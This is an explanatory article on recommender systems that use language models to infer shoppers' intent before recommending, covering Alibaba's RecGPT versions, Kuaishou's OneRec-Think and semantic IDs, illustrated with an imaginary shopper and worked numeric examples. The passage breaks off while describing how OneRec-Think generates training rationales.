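# Recommender systems that infer user intent before recommending

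## Clicks, intent and reflective interest: the background

A recommender system chooses which few items to show a person from a catalog too large to browse. Recommenders fill the home pages of shops such as Amazon and Taobao (Alibaba's Chinese shopping app), and they choose the next clip on short-video apps such as TikTok and Kuaishou. In most of them, a model uses records of what people clicked, watched and bought to predict what a particular person will click, watch or buy next.

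Since 2025, some of the largest platforms have added a step called intent inference before that prediction. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, processes a user's history and produces an explicit description of what the person wants or why they act. The system chooses items only after this step. How much intent inference helps the user depends on what "want" means.

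Lin, an imaginary shopper, has run marathons for years and buys a lot of running gear. Tonight she opens a shopping app to find a fishing reel for her father's birthday. Near the top of the page is a pair of running shoes at 40 percent off, and she taps on it. She already owns four pairs, two of them unworn, and last month she resolved to stop buying shoes on impulse and save for a race abroad.

### How an industrial recommender works

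A platform cannot run its best model on every item in the catalog each time someone opens the app. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, explain that a method that takes minutes to return results is impractical however good the results are, so industrial systems work in stages, starting with models that need little computation and ending with the most demanding ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RecFlow*, published logs from such a system at Kuaishou. For each request, retrieval selects 8,000 videos from a corpus on the order of 100 million. Successive models cut those to 3,000, then 500, then 120, then 10, and the app receives 6. The retrieval model is usually simple. It represents the user and each item as a list of numbers and selects the items whose lists are closest to the user's.

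The ranking model, which comes later, largely determines what the user sees. It scores each remaining item by the behavior it predicts. *E2E-GRec* (2025) gives the usual targets as dwell time, which is how long someone stays on an item, and click-through rate (CTR), which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times items appeared. The code that the social network X released in January 2026 also ranks everything by predicted probabilities of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A final re-ranking pass then adjusts the list for diversity, fairness or revenue.

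The ranking depends on which behavior the model predicts. Suppose it gives the discounted shoes a 12 percent chance of a tap from Lin and, after a tap, a 4 percent chance of a sale at $90. Suppose it gives a fishing reel a 3 percent chance of a tap and, after a tap, a 20 percent chance of a sale at $60. The shoes rank first by expected clicks. The reel ranks first by expected purchases, at 0.6 percent against 0.48 percent. The shoes rank first again by expected sales value, at 43 cents against 36 cents. Shops often face this conflict, and Zou and Sun describe how they balance click rates, conversion rates and total sales value. Video, news and music services put more weight on time spent and return visits.

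After Lin sees the page, the system logs her taps and purchases and trains the next version of its models on them. The later stages normally learn only from items that users saw, and in the Kuaishou data that Li and colleagues released, about 89 percent of the videos were never shown to users. If the page shows Lin the shoes but not the reel, the logs will gain new evidence about her interest in shoes but none about her interest in reels.

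Engineers call this kind of evidence implicit feedback, meaning behavior that they take as a sign of preference without asking the user. Lin's tap on the shoes is an example. Such signals are plentiful but unreliable. An item far down a phone screen may get no taps because nobody scrolled that far, and a model can wrongly count this as lack of interest. Zou and Sun describe how one research team corrected for this problem on Taobao by estimating how likely users were to view each position. Other errors are harder to fix, such as when Lin's purchase of the reel makes her look like an angler.

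Engagement is the wider term for observable use of a platform, including Lin's tap, her purchase, the fifteen minutes she spends in the app and her return tomorrow. Companies test changes to a recommender mainly by measuring their effect on engagement in A/B tests, which are live experiments that randomly give users one of two versions of a system. If shoppers with the old ranking model click on 50 of every 1,000 items they see, and shoppers with the new one click on 53, CTR has risen by 6 percent. On a large platform, even a 1 percent gain can be worth a lot of money. Zou and Sun thought live testing so essential that they restricted their survey to methods that had gone through it. A/B tests give strong evidence about behavior because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference. But the click count rises by the same amount whether Lin taps on the shoes or the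 reel.

### Four meanings of "what the user wants"

Lin wants the shoes if "want" refers to her next action. This sense is the easiest to work with because the action happens within seconds and the logs record it. A model can predict billions of such actions, compare each prediction with what happened, and improve.

The goal of her session is the reel. Jannach and Zanker (2024), in *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems*, reserve the word "intent" for this sense: why a person is using the service right now, as distinct from which items might suit that person in general. They define an intent-aware recommender as one designed "to capture the users' underlying current motivations and goals" and to support them. Their caution that the true intent is usually unknown also applies to later work. Unless someone asks the user, the system has to infer the intent from behavior, and the user's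 goal can change during a visit.

Running is a lasting interest, whatever happens with the fishing reel. RecGPT-V3, a recommender that Alibaba runs on Taobao, stores interests of this kind as short written notes. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a note headed "Outdoor Running" that lists running shoes, GPS watches and marathon nutrition supplements. Another note, on infant care, starts with formula and diapers for a baby of up to six months and later shifts to toddler toys and walkers as the purchases change. A system like this could easily misread the reel, because one purchase could be the start of a hobby or a present for someone else, and the system can tell which only from context or over time.

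Lin's reflective interest is what she would endorse wanting, or be glad to have been shown, after thinking about it. Tonight that probably means reels and no shoe sale. Nothing in her purchase history reveals her resolution, and her tap on the shoes is evidence against it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioral signals, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Economists draw a related distinction between temptation and welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes work by Anwar and Hardt, who formalized this distinction and showed that a recommender can exploit it by steering people toward options that engage them but leave them less satisfied.

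People's clicks often match what they want on reflection. The same review cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalized rankings substantially increased consumer surplus (what a purchase is worth to buyers beyond its price) compared with a uniform list of bestsellers, though the gains were uneven across people. But what a person types into a settings box can differ from their reflective interest. Lin might ask for fewer shoes in a guilty moment and regret it when her old pair splits a week before a race. The fourth sense is hard because neither behavior nor a single statement is enough to establish it.

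### Intent as a hidden variable or a label

Researchers tried to build intent into recommenders long before language models could describe it in words. Jannach and Zanker reviewed 85 papers and found that few defined the term. The early approach was to cover several possible intents at once. Vargas and colleagues treated a user's profile like an ambiguous search query and spread the recommendations over several past interests, so that at least some would match what the user wanted at the time. Lin would see some shoes, some kitchenware and possibly some gifts. The rows on Netflix's home page, such as "continue watching", cover different intents in much the same way.

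Later systems gave their models a small number of hidden variables, typically between 4 and 12, each of which might correspond to an intent. Nobody specifies what these variables stand for. Training sets them to whatever values improve prediction, and it may remain unclear whether they match users' actual purposes. In a live test on Tmall, another Alibaba shop, using seven hidden intents gave the highest click-through rate (CTR). That result is useful for engineering, but it is weak evidence that Tmall's customers have seven distinct reasons for shopping.

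A smaller group of researchers defined the intents in advance. At Spotify, Mehrotra and colleagues showed three million users a survey asking why they had opened the app that day, with options such as finding background music or discovering something new, and received more than 100,000 responses. They found that the signals that predict satisfaction depend on the intent. On a Chinese shopping site, Shi and colleagues asked customers about their purposes, recorded their behavior, and trained a model to infer the purpose from the behavior. The system then switched between recommendation algorithms based on the inferred purpose, and over three months click-through rate, purchases and time spent all rose. These two studies are unusual because they asked users about their intent. More than a third of the papers in Jannach and Zanker's survey used only logged interactions and their timing, and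 only five reported field tests in a working system.

Netflix's version shows how much "intent" could shrink on its way into a model. Oh and Feng (2024), in *IntentRec*, start from a sensible observation: someone might want a horror film with friends even though they never watch horror alone. Their system represents intent by four labels, namely the type of action (continuing a series, say, or discovering something new), the genre, whether the title is a film or a show, and how long ago it came out. A first network predicts these labels from the member's history. The system then merges the predictions into a single list of numbers and passes it, along with the history, to a second network that predicts the next title. Training minimizes one combined error:

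$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{item}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}_i}$$

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the next title, the second penalizes errors in predicting the labels, and λ sets the balance between them. Long viewing sessions count for more in training because Oh and Feng assign them higher business value. Netflix later described the method on its technology blog under the name FM-Intent.

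The labels come from what the member did next, so predicting intent correctly here means predicting behavior correctly, but in less detail. If Lin's shop used the same design, a tap on the shoes would be labeled as a "footwear" intent, and the birthday would not affect the label.

### What changed in 2025

Language models removed the need for a fixed list of intents. Given Lin's history, one can write "probably shopping for a gift" even if no engineer created a category for gifts. In *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's RecGPT team complained that existing systems "learn clicks from clicks". The team used language models to infer users' motives in Taobao's home-page feed. Kuaishou developed OneRec-Think, a model that generates reasoning before it names an item. Earlier research had mostly stopped at small offline tests, but open-ended descriptions of intent were now influencing what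 very large numbers of people saw.

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates about the user before it names any items. For Lin, it might read, "Searches for fishing reels began two days ago, no earlier fishing purchases, medium price range, so probably a present for someone else." Real traces are much longer; *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* reports an average of about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in its task. Generating that much text is slow and expensive when hundreds of millions of people use the feed every day.

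A trace also has to lead to an actual product, and "a mid-priced fishing reel" fits thousands of them. Recommenders traditionally identify items by arbitrary numbers that carry no information about the item, such as book #892 in *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). A semantic ID replaces the number with a short sequence of codes that is similar for similar items. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) converted an item's description into a list of numbers, found the closest match among 256 reference lists and used that match's index as the first code. They then subtracted the match and repeated the process on the remainder, so each further code captures finer detail. Three rounds allow about 16.8 million combinations, and a fourth code separates items that would otherwise have the same ID. An item with the codes (10, 21,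 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32). A model can then generate the next item's codes one after another, much as it generates words.

The codes are coarse. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang and Li (2026) tested eight ways of constructing them on Amazon product data. On average, the codes preserved only 32.2 percent of each item's ten nearest neighbors. Changing the order of the fields in a product description gave 38.4 percent of items a different ID. A system could therefore infer Lin's purpose correctly and still fail to find the right reel in the catalog.

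Suppose, though, that the system correctly infers that Lin runs, needs a present by Saturday and rarely resists a discount on shoes. It could use this knowledge to fill her page with reels or to choose the best moment to show her the shoes. Does intent inference serve the interests that people endorse on reflection, or does it give engagement optimization a stronger model of the user?

The RecGPT team holds that inferring motives serves users better, because a system that understands why people act can look beyond what they have already clicked. A second view is that inferring motives strengthens engagement optimization, because the system still uses its richer account of the user to pursue the same behavioral targets. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives this worry a formal basis. A third view is that users should state or correct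 their own intent. The *Compass* system (2026) lets people write down "reflective preferences" while they scroll through a video feed, and it keeps realigning the feed with those preferences because users' own behavior can gradually pull it away.

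## The case for inferring motives, and how RecGPT does it

A recommender that learns from clicks learns which items go together. If people who buy running shoes often buy running socks, it shows socks to the next person who buys shoes, without inferring why that person runs. Alibaba's *RecGPT Technical Report* argues that this kind of learning harms both users and sellers. Users keep seeing more of what they and similar people have already chosen, so they see a narrower range of goods. Products that already sell well get more exposure, which brings more clicks and then still more exposure, while lesser-known products collect too few clicks for the model to learn much about them.

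*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives a statistical explanation for the pull toward popular goods in an appendix. Almost anyone may click on a popular item, so a model that aims only at clicks tends to pick popular items over items that fit the shopper's purpose. Suppose 5 percent of all shoppers would tap on a bestselling phone case, and 20 percent of people who want fishing gear would tap on a certain reel. If the model estimates a one-in-ten chance that Lin wants fishing gear, the reel's expected tap rate is only 2 percent, and the model recommends the phone case instead. Once that chance rises above one in four, the reel ranks first, so a better estimate of her purpose would correct the mistake.

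The team addresses this by estimating the user's purpose directly. A language model has learned from ordinary text that new parents check the temperature of bathwater and that marathon runners train through the winter. It can apply this knowledge to someone's shopping history even if no earlier customer with a similar history bought a bath thermometer. The team therefore expects that a model that reasons about motives will find needs the log does not show, and describes the goal of recommendation as serving "what every user truly needs".

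Inferring motives works only if a language model can infer them correctly from shopping records and people are better off when a shop acts on them. RecGPT's design and quality checks mostly address whether the inferences are accurate, and offer much less evidence that people are better off.

### Deliberate actions and the written profile

The team published the first version, RecGPT-V1, in July 2025. It works inside "Guess What You Like", the feed on Taobao's home page. *RecGPT Technical Report* illustrates it with the example of a 30-year-old woman in Hangzhou. Over three years, her searches included qipao (fitted traditional Chinese dresses), clothing with ink-painting designs, baby sun hats, adjustable desks for children and glowing spinning toys.

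The first obstacle is the length of users' histories. Taobao users have more than 37,000 records each on average, and the language model can process 128,000 tokens at once, which leaves about three and a half tokens per record. A typical Chinese product title takes about a dozen. V1 therefore has to drop most of the history, and its choice of what to keep is the best part of the design. It keeps purchases, favorites, cart additions, searches, and clicks after which the shopper studied the product's details or read its reviews. It drops other clicks because they are noisy and less informative about a person's interests.

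So if Lin quickly left the page for the discounted shoes, her tap on them would never reach the model that writes her profile, but her searches for a fishing reel would. A search is the closest thing in most shopping logs to a statement of intent, since the shopper chose the words.

V1 then compresses what remains. A language model cuts each product description down to core attributes such as name, category and brand. The system groups the user's actions by day for the past month, by month for the rest of the past year, and by year before that. Finally, it merges items that share the same dates and types of action, so each line lists the dates and actions once, followed by the items. Compression raises the share of histories that fit within the model's limit from 88 to 98 percent, and the model processes them 29 percent more efficiently. However, it also removes detail about timing. If Lin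 has bought her father a present in the same week every year, the older purchases now show only the year, so the history no longer contains the pattern that would explain tonight's search.

The profile model receives the compressed history, the user's age, gender and location, and a list of preset interests. It writes out an average of 16.1 interests per user, which the system refreshes every two weeks. For the woman in Hangzhou, it named two main interests, "Fashion styling" and "Parenting and baby care".

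RecGPT defines an interest by two criteria. The first, "Willingness", is that the interest must be voluntary, which means that it comes from curiosity, passion or a sense of fulfillment that fits the person's values. Buying cleaning products out of necessity does not make cleaning a hobby. The second is that the person's behavior must strongly support the interest. A tennis racket supports an interest in tennis, but merchandise from *The Prince of Tennis* probably belongs to a fan of the animated series. Yoga pants alone do not support an interest in yoga, because some people just like the clothes.

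Human raters applied both criteria to the models' output. They passed 74.4 percent of the interests that the deployed model wrote, compared with 59.7 percent for Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, before the team adapted it to the task. The raters had to judge willingness from the shoppers' behavior, without input from the shoppers themselves.

Gifts make it difficult to infer motives from purchases. The instructions tell the model to check purchases against the user's gender, age and other attributes, and to exclude gifts that do not fit. They also warn against relying on a single action or a short burst of buying. Both rules would probably keep fishing out of Lin's profile, correctly, but if a woman had just taken up fishing, they could hide her interest from the system for months. One of the team's examples of a bad prediction is a calcium supplement for the elderly, offered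 to a 20-year-old with no relevant history. Ruling out that product is reasonable for most 20-year-olds, but not for one who has begun to look after a grandmother.

### From interests to products

A second language model turns the user's profile into item tags, which are short descriptions of products the user may want, such as "outdoor waterproof non-slip hiking boots". The model must write at least 50 tags for each user, link each one to an interest and give a reason for it. For the woman in Hangzhou, the tags included "Linen-blend Wide-leg Coordinates" and "Baby Bath Temperature Sensor". Human raters checked whether tags were relevant, specific, consistent with the user's history and about products that exist, and they passed 88.8 percent of the deployed model's tags.

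The bath sensor shows what the designers hope for. None of the searches the team lists for this woman relates to bathing, but a parent of a baby could well be glad of the suggestion. The suggestion is still a guess that depends on another guess, that she also has a baby at home. A child old enough for a desk no longer needs a bath sensor, and the sun hat could have been for a niece.

At this stage, V1 uses ordinary clicks again. The tag model receives the user's click sequence, purchases, searches and written profile, and predicts what the user might interact with next. V1's careful selection of evidence therefore protects the profile more than the recommendation.

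V1's tag model must not suggest anything that the user clicked on, bought or searched for in the past month. This rule keeps a shop from advertising a washing machine to someone who has just bought one. But Lin searched for reels two days ago, so the rule would also keep reels out of her tags on the one evening she needs them, though other parts of Taobao's system could still retrieve one. The rule shows that V1 is designed to infer lasting interests and suggest products related to them, whereas Jannach and Zanker's survey reserved the word "intent" for the goal of the current visit.

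To get from tags to products, V1 adds tags to the usual comparison of users and items as lists of numbers. Three small neural networks produce the lists. The system scores each item once against the user and once against the tag, and combines the two scores:

$$\hat{y} = \beta\, \hat{y}_{\text{user–item}} + (1-\beta)\, \hat{y}_{\text{tag–item}}$$

The user–item score reflects past behavior, because engineers train it to rank clicked items above items the user did not click. The tag–item score reflects the inferred interest. Engineers also choose β, which sets the balance between the two scores, and a higher β gives more weight to past behavior. Suppose the model writes the tag "reflective vest for night running" for Lin. A pair of running shoes scores 0.9 on her past behavior and 0.3 on the tag, while a vest scores 0.5 and 0.9. With β at 0.5, the vest ranks first, by 0.7 to 0.6. With the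 same tag and β at 0.8, the shoes rank first, by 0.78 to 0.58.

The retrieved items then go to Taobao's existing ranking model. The team presents this as a practical advantage, since V1 improves the candidates without changing the later stages. It also means that the stage with the most influence over Lin's page still ranks items by her predicted behavior.

### Personas, the weather and a revenue threshold

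After V1 went live, the team added more routes, each with a language model and its own extra information, such as the weather, the season or trending events. Every route processed the user's full history, which averaged 32,000 tokens even after compression, and 13.46 percent of the candidates the routes produced were duplicates. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (December 2025) describes a redesign that divides the work instead.

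In V2, a model called the planner processes the user's history once, together with their profile and current conditions outside the shop. It splits the user's likely intent into several personas, each describing one facet. A separate expert model writes item tags for each persona. A final model, the arbiter, evaluates all the tags together and selects those that fit the user and do not repeat one another.

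The team gives the example of a 35-year-old woman in Tianjin in early autumn, when the weather was cooling and the Mid-Autumn Festival and Halloween were approaching. The planner produced three expert personas, for women's fashion, children's products and health. The fashion expert suggested a wool-blend cardigan. The children's products expert suggested a moisturizing lotion for the dry season and a Halloween costume, and the health expert suggested adjustable dumbbells, partly because of her past interest in fitness. The arbiter chose the cardigan, the lotion and the dumbbells, which the page then showed her.

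This supports the claim that a language model can find needs that the log does not contain. A click history doesn't reflect this week's cold front until people react to it, but a model with general knowledge can connect cold weather to cardigans immediately. Much of the added information, though, applies equally to everyone nearby. Many people in Tianjin may need a cardigan when the temperature drops, so the forecast helps the system find a timely product but adds little to its understanding of this particular woman.

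V2 shortens the history further. A small network converts each product title or search into a single unit that the language model processes in place of the words, so a 12-token title for a pair of slippers takes up one position. In the team's example, a history of 21,349 tokens shrinks to 5,158, while the user's attributes and the dates stay in plain language. To check that the units preserve meaning, the team trained the network on questions about the products, such as what the slippers are made of and which season they suit. The compression, the new division of labor and other engineering changes together cut the system's use of computing hardware by 60 percent.

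An appendix explains how many of the resulting items reach the page. Space in the feed is limited, and products from the intent models compete for it with products from Taobao's established methods. V2 gives each intent-derived item *i* a score:

$$h_i = s_i + \alpha\,(o_i - \bar{o}) + r$$

Here *s* is the expected revenue from clicks on the item, *o* is the expected revenue from sales of it, and *ō* is the average expected sales revenue of all candidates. The weight α sets how much sales count. The last term, *r*, rises when the feed contains too few intent-derived items and falls when there are too many. The item gets a place only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold.

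Suppose the dumbbells and the lotion are the only two candidates, with α at 0.5, *r* at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.65. The dumbbells have an expected click revenue of 0.4 and an expected sales revenue of 1.2. The lotion's figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Average sales revenue is then 0.8, so the dumbbells score 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 and go on the page. The lotion scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 and is left out. The mother may need the lotion more, but the formula does not include need. The term *r* does reserve some room for unfamiliar products that would not be chosen on revenue alone, but it applies to a group of items, and revenue still determines the choice within that group.

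### A lasting memory

V2's planner still had to process a user's full history from scratch every time. For very active users, it processed about 55,000 tokens per pass and accounted for roughly 95 percent of the computation used for intent analysis. It also repeatedly inferred the same facts, such as how often a person reorders diapers or which brands they stick to. RecGPT-V3, published in July 2026, replaces the full history with a stored memory of the user, called the Memory Hub.

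The memory consists of short notes, each about one pattern in a person's behavior. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives an example labeled "K-pop Fandom", which describes a dedicated fan of a girl group who orders albums in advance, collects merchandise and goes to concerts. The note also lists preferred brands, the months in which the person was most active and the ID numbers of the supporting records. Engineers can use these numbers to trace the claim back to purchases and searches. Labels come from a list of several hundred patterns, and the model may add a new one when none fits. The notes use 94.5 percent fewer tokens than the history they summarize.

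Every two months, a language model updates the notes with the actions that the user has taken since the last round. The rule for each existing note is simple:

$$m_k^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \text{Update}(m_k, \Delta B_k) & \text{if } \Delta B_k \neq \emptyset \\ m_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *m* is a note and Δ*B* is the set of new actions related to it. The model rewrites the note if Δ*B* contains any actions and otherwise leaves it unchanged. New actions that match no existing note can start a new one.

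The infant-care note shows why the model rewrites notes instead of only adding to them. Once the parent buys toddler toys and walkers, the model changes the summary from a baby of up to six months to one of six to twelve months. If it only added lines, the note would describe both stages at once, and the system might keep suggesting newborn clothes. In the same round, the model leaves the notes on running and photography unchanged because no new activity relates to them, and it starts a note on a first-time pet owner after purchases of pet food and grooming supplies. Between rounds, the planner works from the notes and the most recent actions. Including the updates to the notes, this takes 44.2 percent of the computation that V2 needed to model users.

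Infant care is an easy case because babies grow on a known schedule and their parents keep buying things. The update rule works less well when the important change is that someone stops buying. If Lin keeps her resolution and buys no running gear for two months, she produces no new running-related actions, so her note doesn't change. The same would happen to the infant-care note of someone who has lost a baby. Each note records when the person was active, so a later model could detect the gap. But the update rule responds only to behavior, so it can't distinguish deliberate restraint from ordinary inactivity.

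Human annotators checked the notes and found that the label correctly described the behavior in 82.89 percent of 2,514 cases, so about one label in six was wrong. Such an error can last, because the update works from the existing notes and the newest actions without going back to the full history. The annotators also checked 21,268 of the supporting records and found that 95.27 percent belonged to the pattern that cited them, so the model seldom cites irrelevant evidence. They examined notes from the first compression of a user's history, so the figures do not cover mistakes that build up over several updates.

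These are good results for summarizing behavior, but identifying a motive is harder. An annotator can look at purchases of albums and concert merchandise and confirm that "K-pop Fandom" is a fair description, but the purchases might look the same if a father bought everything for his daughter.

### Why tags needed codes

V3 also changes how the system gets from intent to products, because a tag matches too many products. Lin may need wide, inexpensive running shoes, but much of what her history shows about such preferences is lost when the model reduces it to a phrase. The team calls the tag a bottleneck between reasoning and retrieval.

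V3's model can therefore identify items by semantic ID as well as by tag. Each ID has two codes, each with 32,768 options, which allows about 1.07 billion combinations. The codes draw on each item's text, image and attributes. To decide which items count as similar, the team took pairs that often appear together in shopping logs and discarded those whose descriptions and images were too different.

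So V3's own vocabulary includes the co-occurrence patterns that the team criticized. The team welcomes this because the codes carry details about items that ordinary language cannot convey. In its comparison of the two ways of expressing intent, a tag covered 1.40 product categories on average, while the semantic IDs generated alongside it together covered 0.84. That fits the claim that general knowledge widens the range of recommendations. But between random pairs of users, the categories from tags overlapped by 11.36 percent and those from semantic IDs by only 4.61 percent.

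Part of this difference arises because broader sets overlap more easily. The team's explanation is that tags rely on knowledge that is the same for everyone. A language model draws on what runners typically need, so it suggests similar things to many of them. The shopping log contributes more of what sets Lin apart from other runners. This weakens the contrast between systems that understand people and systems that merely count clicks, as does the team's retrieval test. Among the top 500 retrieved items, tags alone captured 15.0 percent of what users went on to interact with, semantic IDs alone 15.4 percent, and the two together 15.7 percent.

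The team's case study shows how the parts work together. One Taobao user had notes on technology, badminton and baby care. The system updated the badminton note based on the user's recent searches and clicks related to Astrox, a line of badminton rackets. The model then reasoned about the user in a few latent tokens, learned units that stand in for a long written explanation. Converted back into words, the reasoning described a serious player with an attacking style who needed full-carbon rackets, strings and maintenance tools. The system used semantic IDs to connect those needs to particular products.

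### A smaller model on the phone

A note that changes every two months is too slow to reflect a user's switch from running shoes to fishing reels within ten minutes. The planner receives recent actions, but only after the phone sends them to a data center, and running a large language model there every time a user's interest changes would be slow and expensive. *RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from May 2026 that puts a language model on the phone.

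The model on the phone has to be small. V3 builds on a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the phone version uses a compressed model with 0.6 billion. It also has a narrower task, predicting what the user will search for next. When Lin puts the reel in her cart, the phone combines her recent actions with her profile, and the model might write "braided fishing line". A retrieval system then finds matching products and sends them back to the app. Zhang and colleagues deployed the system on four Taobao pages: the shopping cart, the payment confirmation, the shipment tracker and the order list.

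Even a small model uses memory and processing time, so the phone runs it only after actions that suggest a strong intent, and only if the user's interests seem to have changed. The system labels each recent action by category, brand or type of intent, and it compares the latest labels with those from the last time the model ran:

$$\Delta_{\text{intent}} = 0.4\,\Delta H + 0.3\,(1 - J) + 0.3\,D$$

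The first term, Δ*H*, is the change in entropy, which measures how evenly the user's attention is spread over labels. *J* is the proportion of labels that the two periods share. *D* measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The model runs if the total exceeds 0.8.

Suppose Lin has been looking at four kinds of running gear in equal measure and then looks only at fishing reels. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, which contributes 0.8. The two periods share no labels, so the other two terms contribute 0.3 each, the total is 1.4, and the model runs. Now suppose she had been dividing her attention equally between running shoes and running clothes, and switches to dividing it equally between fishing reels and fishing line. Her interest has changed completely but is no more or less concentrated than before, so the first term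 is 0, the total is 0.6, and the model does not run. With these settings, the phone can miss a complete change of purpose, although it easily detects a change in how concentrated her interest is.

The choice of pages affects what this kind of intent inference is good for. After Lin has paid for the reel, a suggestion of matching line could save her father a trip to the shop, but she has already bought what she came for. On the payment, shipping and order pages, the model is used to find another purchase for someone who has finished shopping, and its prediction of her next search may be what gives her the idea to search again.

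A successor followed in August, described in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (Huang, 2026). Huang points out that several searches may be reasonable after the same sequence of actions, and that a system wastes effort if it reasons as long about simple cases as about difficult ones. The new version writes a short rationale that keeps only the evidence relevant to the prediction, and it divides the work between the phone and the data center according to the available computing budget. Huang reports that, with a fuller set of training rewards, the quality score of the predicted searches rose from 73.2 to 78.6 percent and serious failures fell from 3.6 to 1.6 percent.

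Alibaba is moving in the same direction on its home page. In July 2026, its Taobao and Tmall division presented DREAM, a layer of several expert agents that infers the user's state in real time and steers the existing recommender in the "Guess What You Like" feed. According to 凤凰网科技's report *阿里硬核少年技术节5.0开幕，发布AIGX技术体系四项成果* (2026), the company already shows each person a different page and now wants that page to change from moment to moment.

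### Inferred motives and endorsed ones

The designers' case is strongest at V1's first step. Searching for a reel or putting one in the cart takes more thought than tapping on a discount, and is better evidence of what Lin came to do. A profile that draws on searches, favorites and purchases should reflect her goals better than a list of everything she tapped. The later steps give up some of this advantage. V2's planner includes clicks in the user's history, and V3's experts work from a persona and the user's recent clicks. In one reasoning trace that the team reconstructed from latent tokens, the inferred motive has become a means of predicting clicks, and the model's restated task is to recommend the products that the user is "most likely to click next".

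People also don't always approve, on reflection, of what they deliberately do. Lin bought all four pairs of her running shoes but hasn't worn two of them, yet a purchase is among the strongest evidence the profile model receives. In the log, an impulse purchase looks more deliberate than a sensible idea she never acted on.

V1's willingness criterion comes closer than anything else in RecGPT to the idea of a reflective interest, because it refers to people's values and aspirations. But it separates hobbies from chores, which is different from separating wants that people endorse from wants that they regret. Running easily meets the criterion, for example, and the system can then suggest more shoes. The team's examples of necessity include learning skills for one's career, so the criterion would exclude this from the interests of someone studying for a better job, even though they may care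 about it more than about any hobby.

The RecGPT team could fairly answer that no log records endorsement, and that a shop with some idea of people's motives is better placed to serve them than a shop with none. That is a good reason to start from motives rather than raw clicks. But RecGPT still assumes that because Lin is a runner, she would be glad to see running shoes tonight. She could agree with everything in the note about her outdoor running and still not want the shop to act on it this month. Annotators can check the note against her purchases, but they would have to ask Lin whether she wants the shop to use it.

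## Models that reason before they choose an item

RecGPT's language models describe what a shopper may want, and later stages choose the product. Kuaishou's OneRec family of models instead generates the item directly.

A generative recommender treats a person's history as a kind of text in which the words are item codes. It processes the semantic IDs of the things the person has watched or bought, then produces the codes of the next item one at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec-Think*, write the task as

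$$s_{n+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

Here *s* with a subscript is the ID of one item in the history, and ~ means that the model draws the next ID from the probabilities on the right. The model also ranks the candidates by those probabilities, so one model can do both retrieval and ranking.

Suppose Lin's shop used such a model, with three codes per item. For the discounted shoes, the model gives the first code a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.3 given the first two. The probability of the shoes is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probabilities for the reel's codes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.04, so the model ranks the shoes above the reel.

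A model trained only on codes has no way to write down that the reel is a present. Kuaishou's OneRec team explains in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) that such a model learns which items tend to follow which, and that nobody can build a meaningful chain of thought out of item codes alone. OneRec-Think therefore starts from a language model and splits the prediction into two steps:

$$\tau \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_1, \dots, s_n), \qquad s_{n+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_1, \dots, s_n, \tau)$$

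The model first writes a reasoning trace τ based on the user's history, then generates the item based on both the history and the trace. If the model infers in the trace that Lin is shopping for a present, the probability of the first fishing code might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and that of the first running code might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If the probabilities of the later codes stay the same, the reel now has a probability of 0.24 and the shoes 0.012.

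Reasoning before choosing an item works only if the model has learned to write good reasoning traces. Platforms have no record of what users were thinking, so engineers have to create the training examples, and their method determines what the model treats as a motive.

### Rationales written after the choice

The language model must first learn what the codes mean. Liu and colleagues added 24,576 codes, 8,192 for each of three levels, to the vocabulary of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. At first they adjusted only the numbers that represent the new codes and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained on profiles that mix codes with ordinary words. One sample profile describes a man in Beijing who searched for "best space opera novels" and liked a video, which appears as three codes next to a caption about the Andromeda galaxy. Training on many such profiles moves the numbers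 for the codes close to those for related words.

After this warm-up, the team trained the whole model. About two-thirds of the training data consisted of next-item prediction tasks, and another quarter consisted of more mixed profiles. The rest was ordinary text, which keeps the model from losing its command of language, and tasks that involved describing items from their codes.

This gives the model only an approximate understanding of items. In one of the team's examples from Amazon's beauty products, the model recovered the exact name of a honey skin cream from its codes but classified it as a cleanser instead of a lotion. In another, it described a 15-color makeup palette as having 25 colors. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (He, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter check on a smaller model trained to link codes and descriptions.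 On beauty products, that model named the top-level category correctly 98 percent of the time, but that level is usually just "Beauty". It got the full category right in 7 percent of cases and the product's title in none. Kuaishou trains on far more data, so its models probably do better, but a trace about fine differences between items requires more than a rough understanding of each item.

Liu and colleagues next generated a rationale for each training case. They took an item the user had chosen and searched the user's history for the ten items most similar to it. They then gave the model those ten items and the chosen one, and prompted it to explain why the choice suited this person. In their example, the selected history includes videos on sourdough, chef's knife skills, handmade pasta and stand mixers, and the user then watched a guide to French pastry. In the model's rationale, the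 user had moved from basic skills to demanding projects, and French pastry was "a natural next step".

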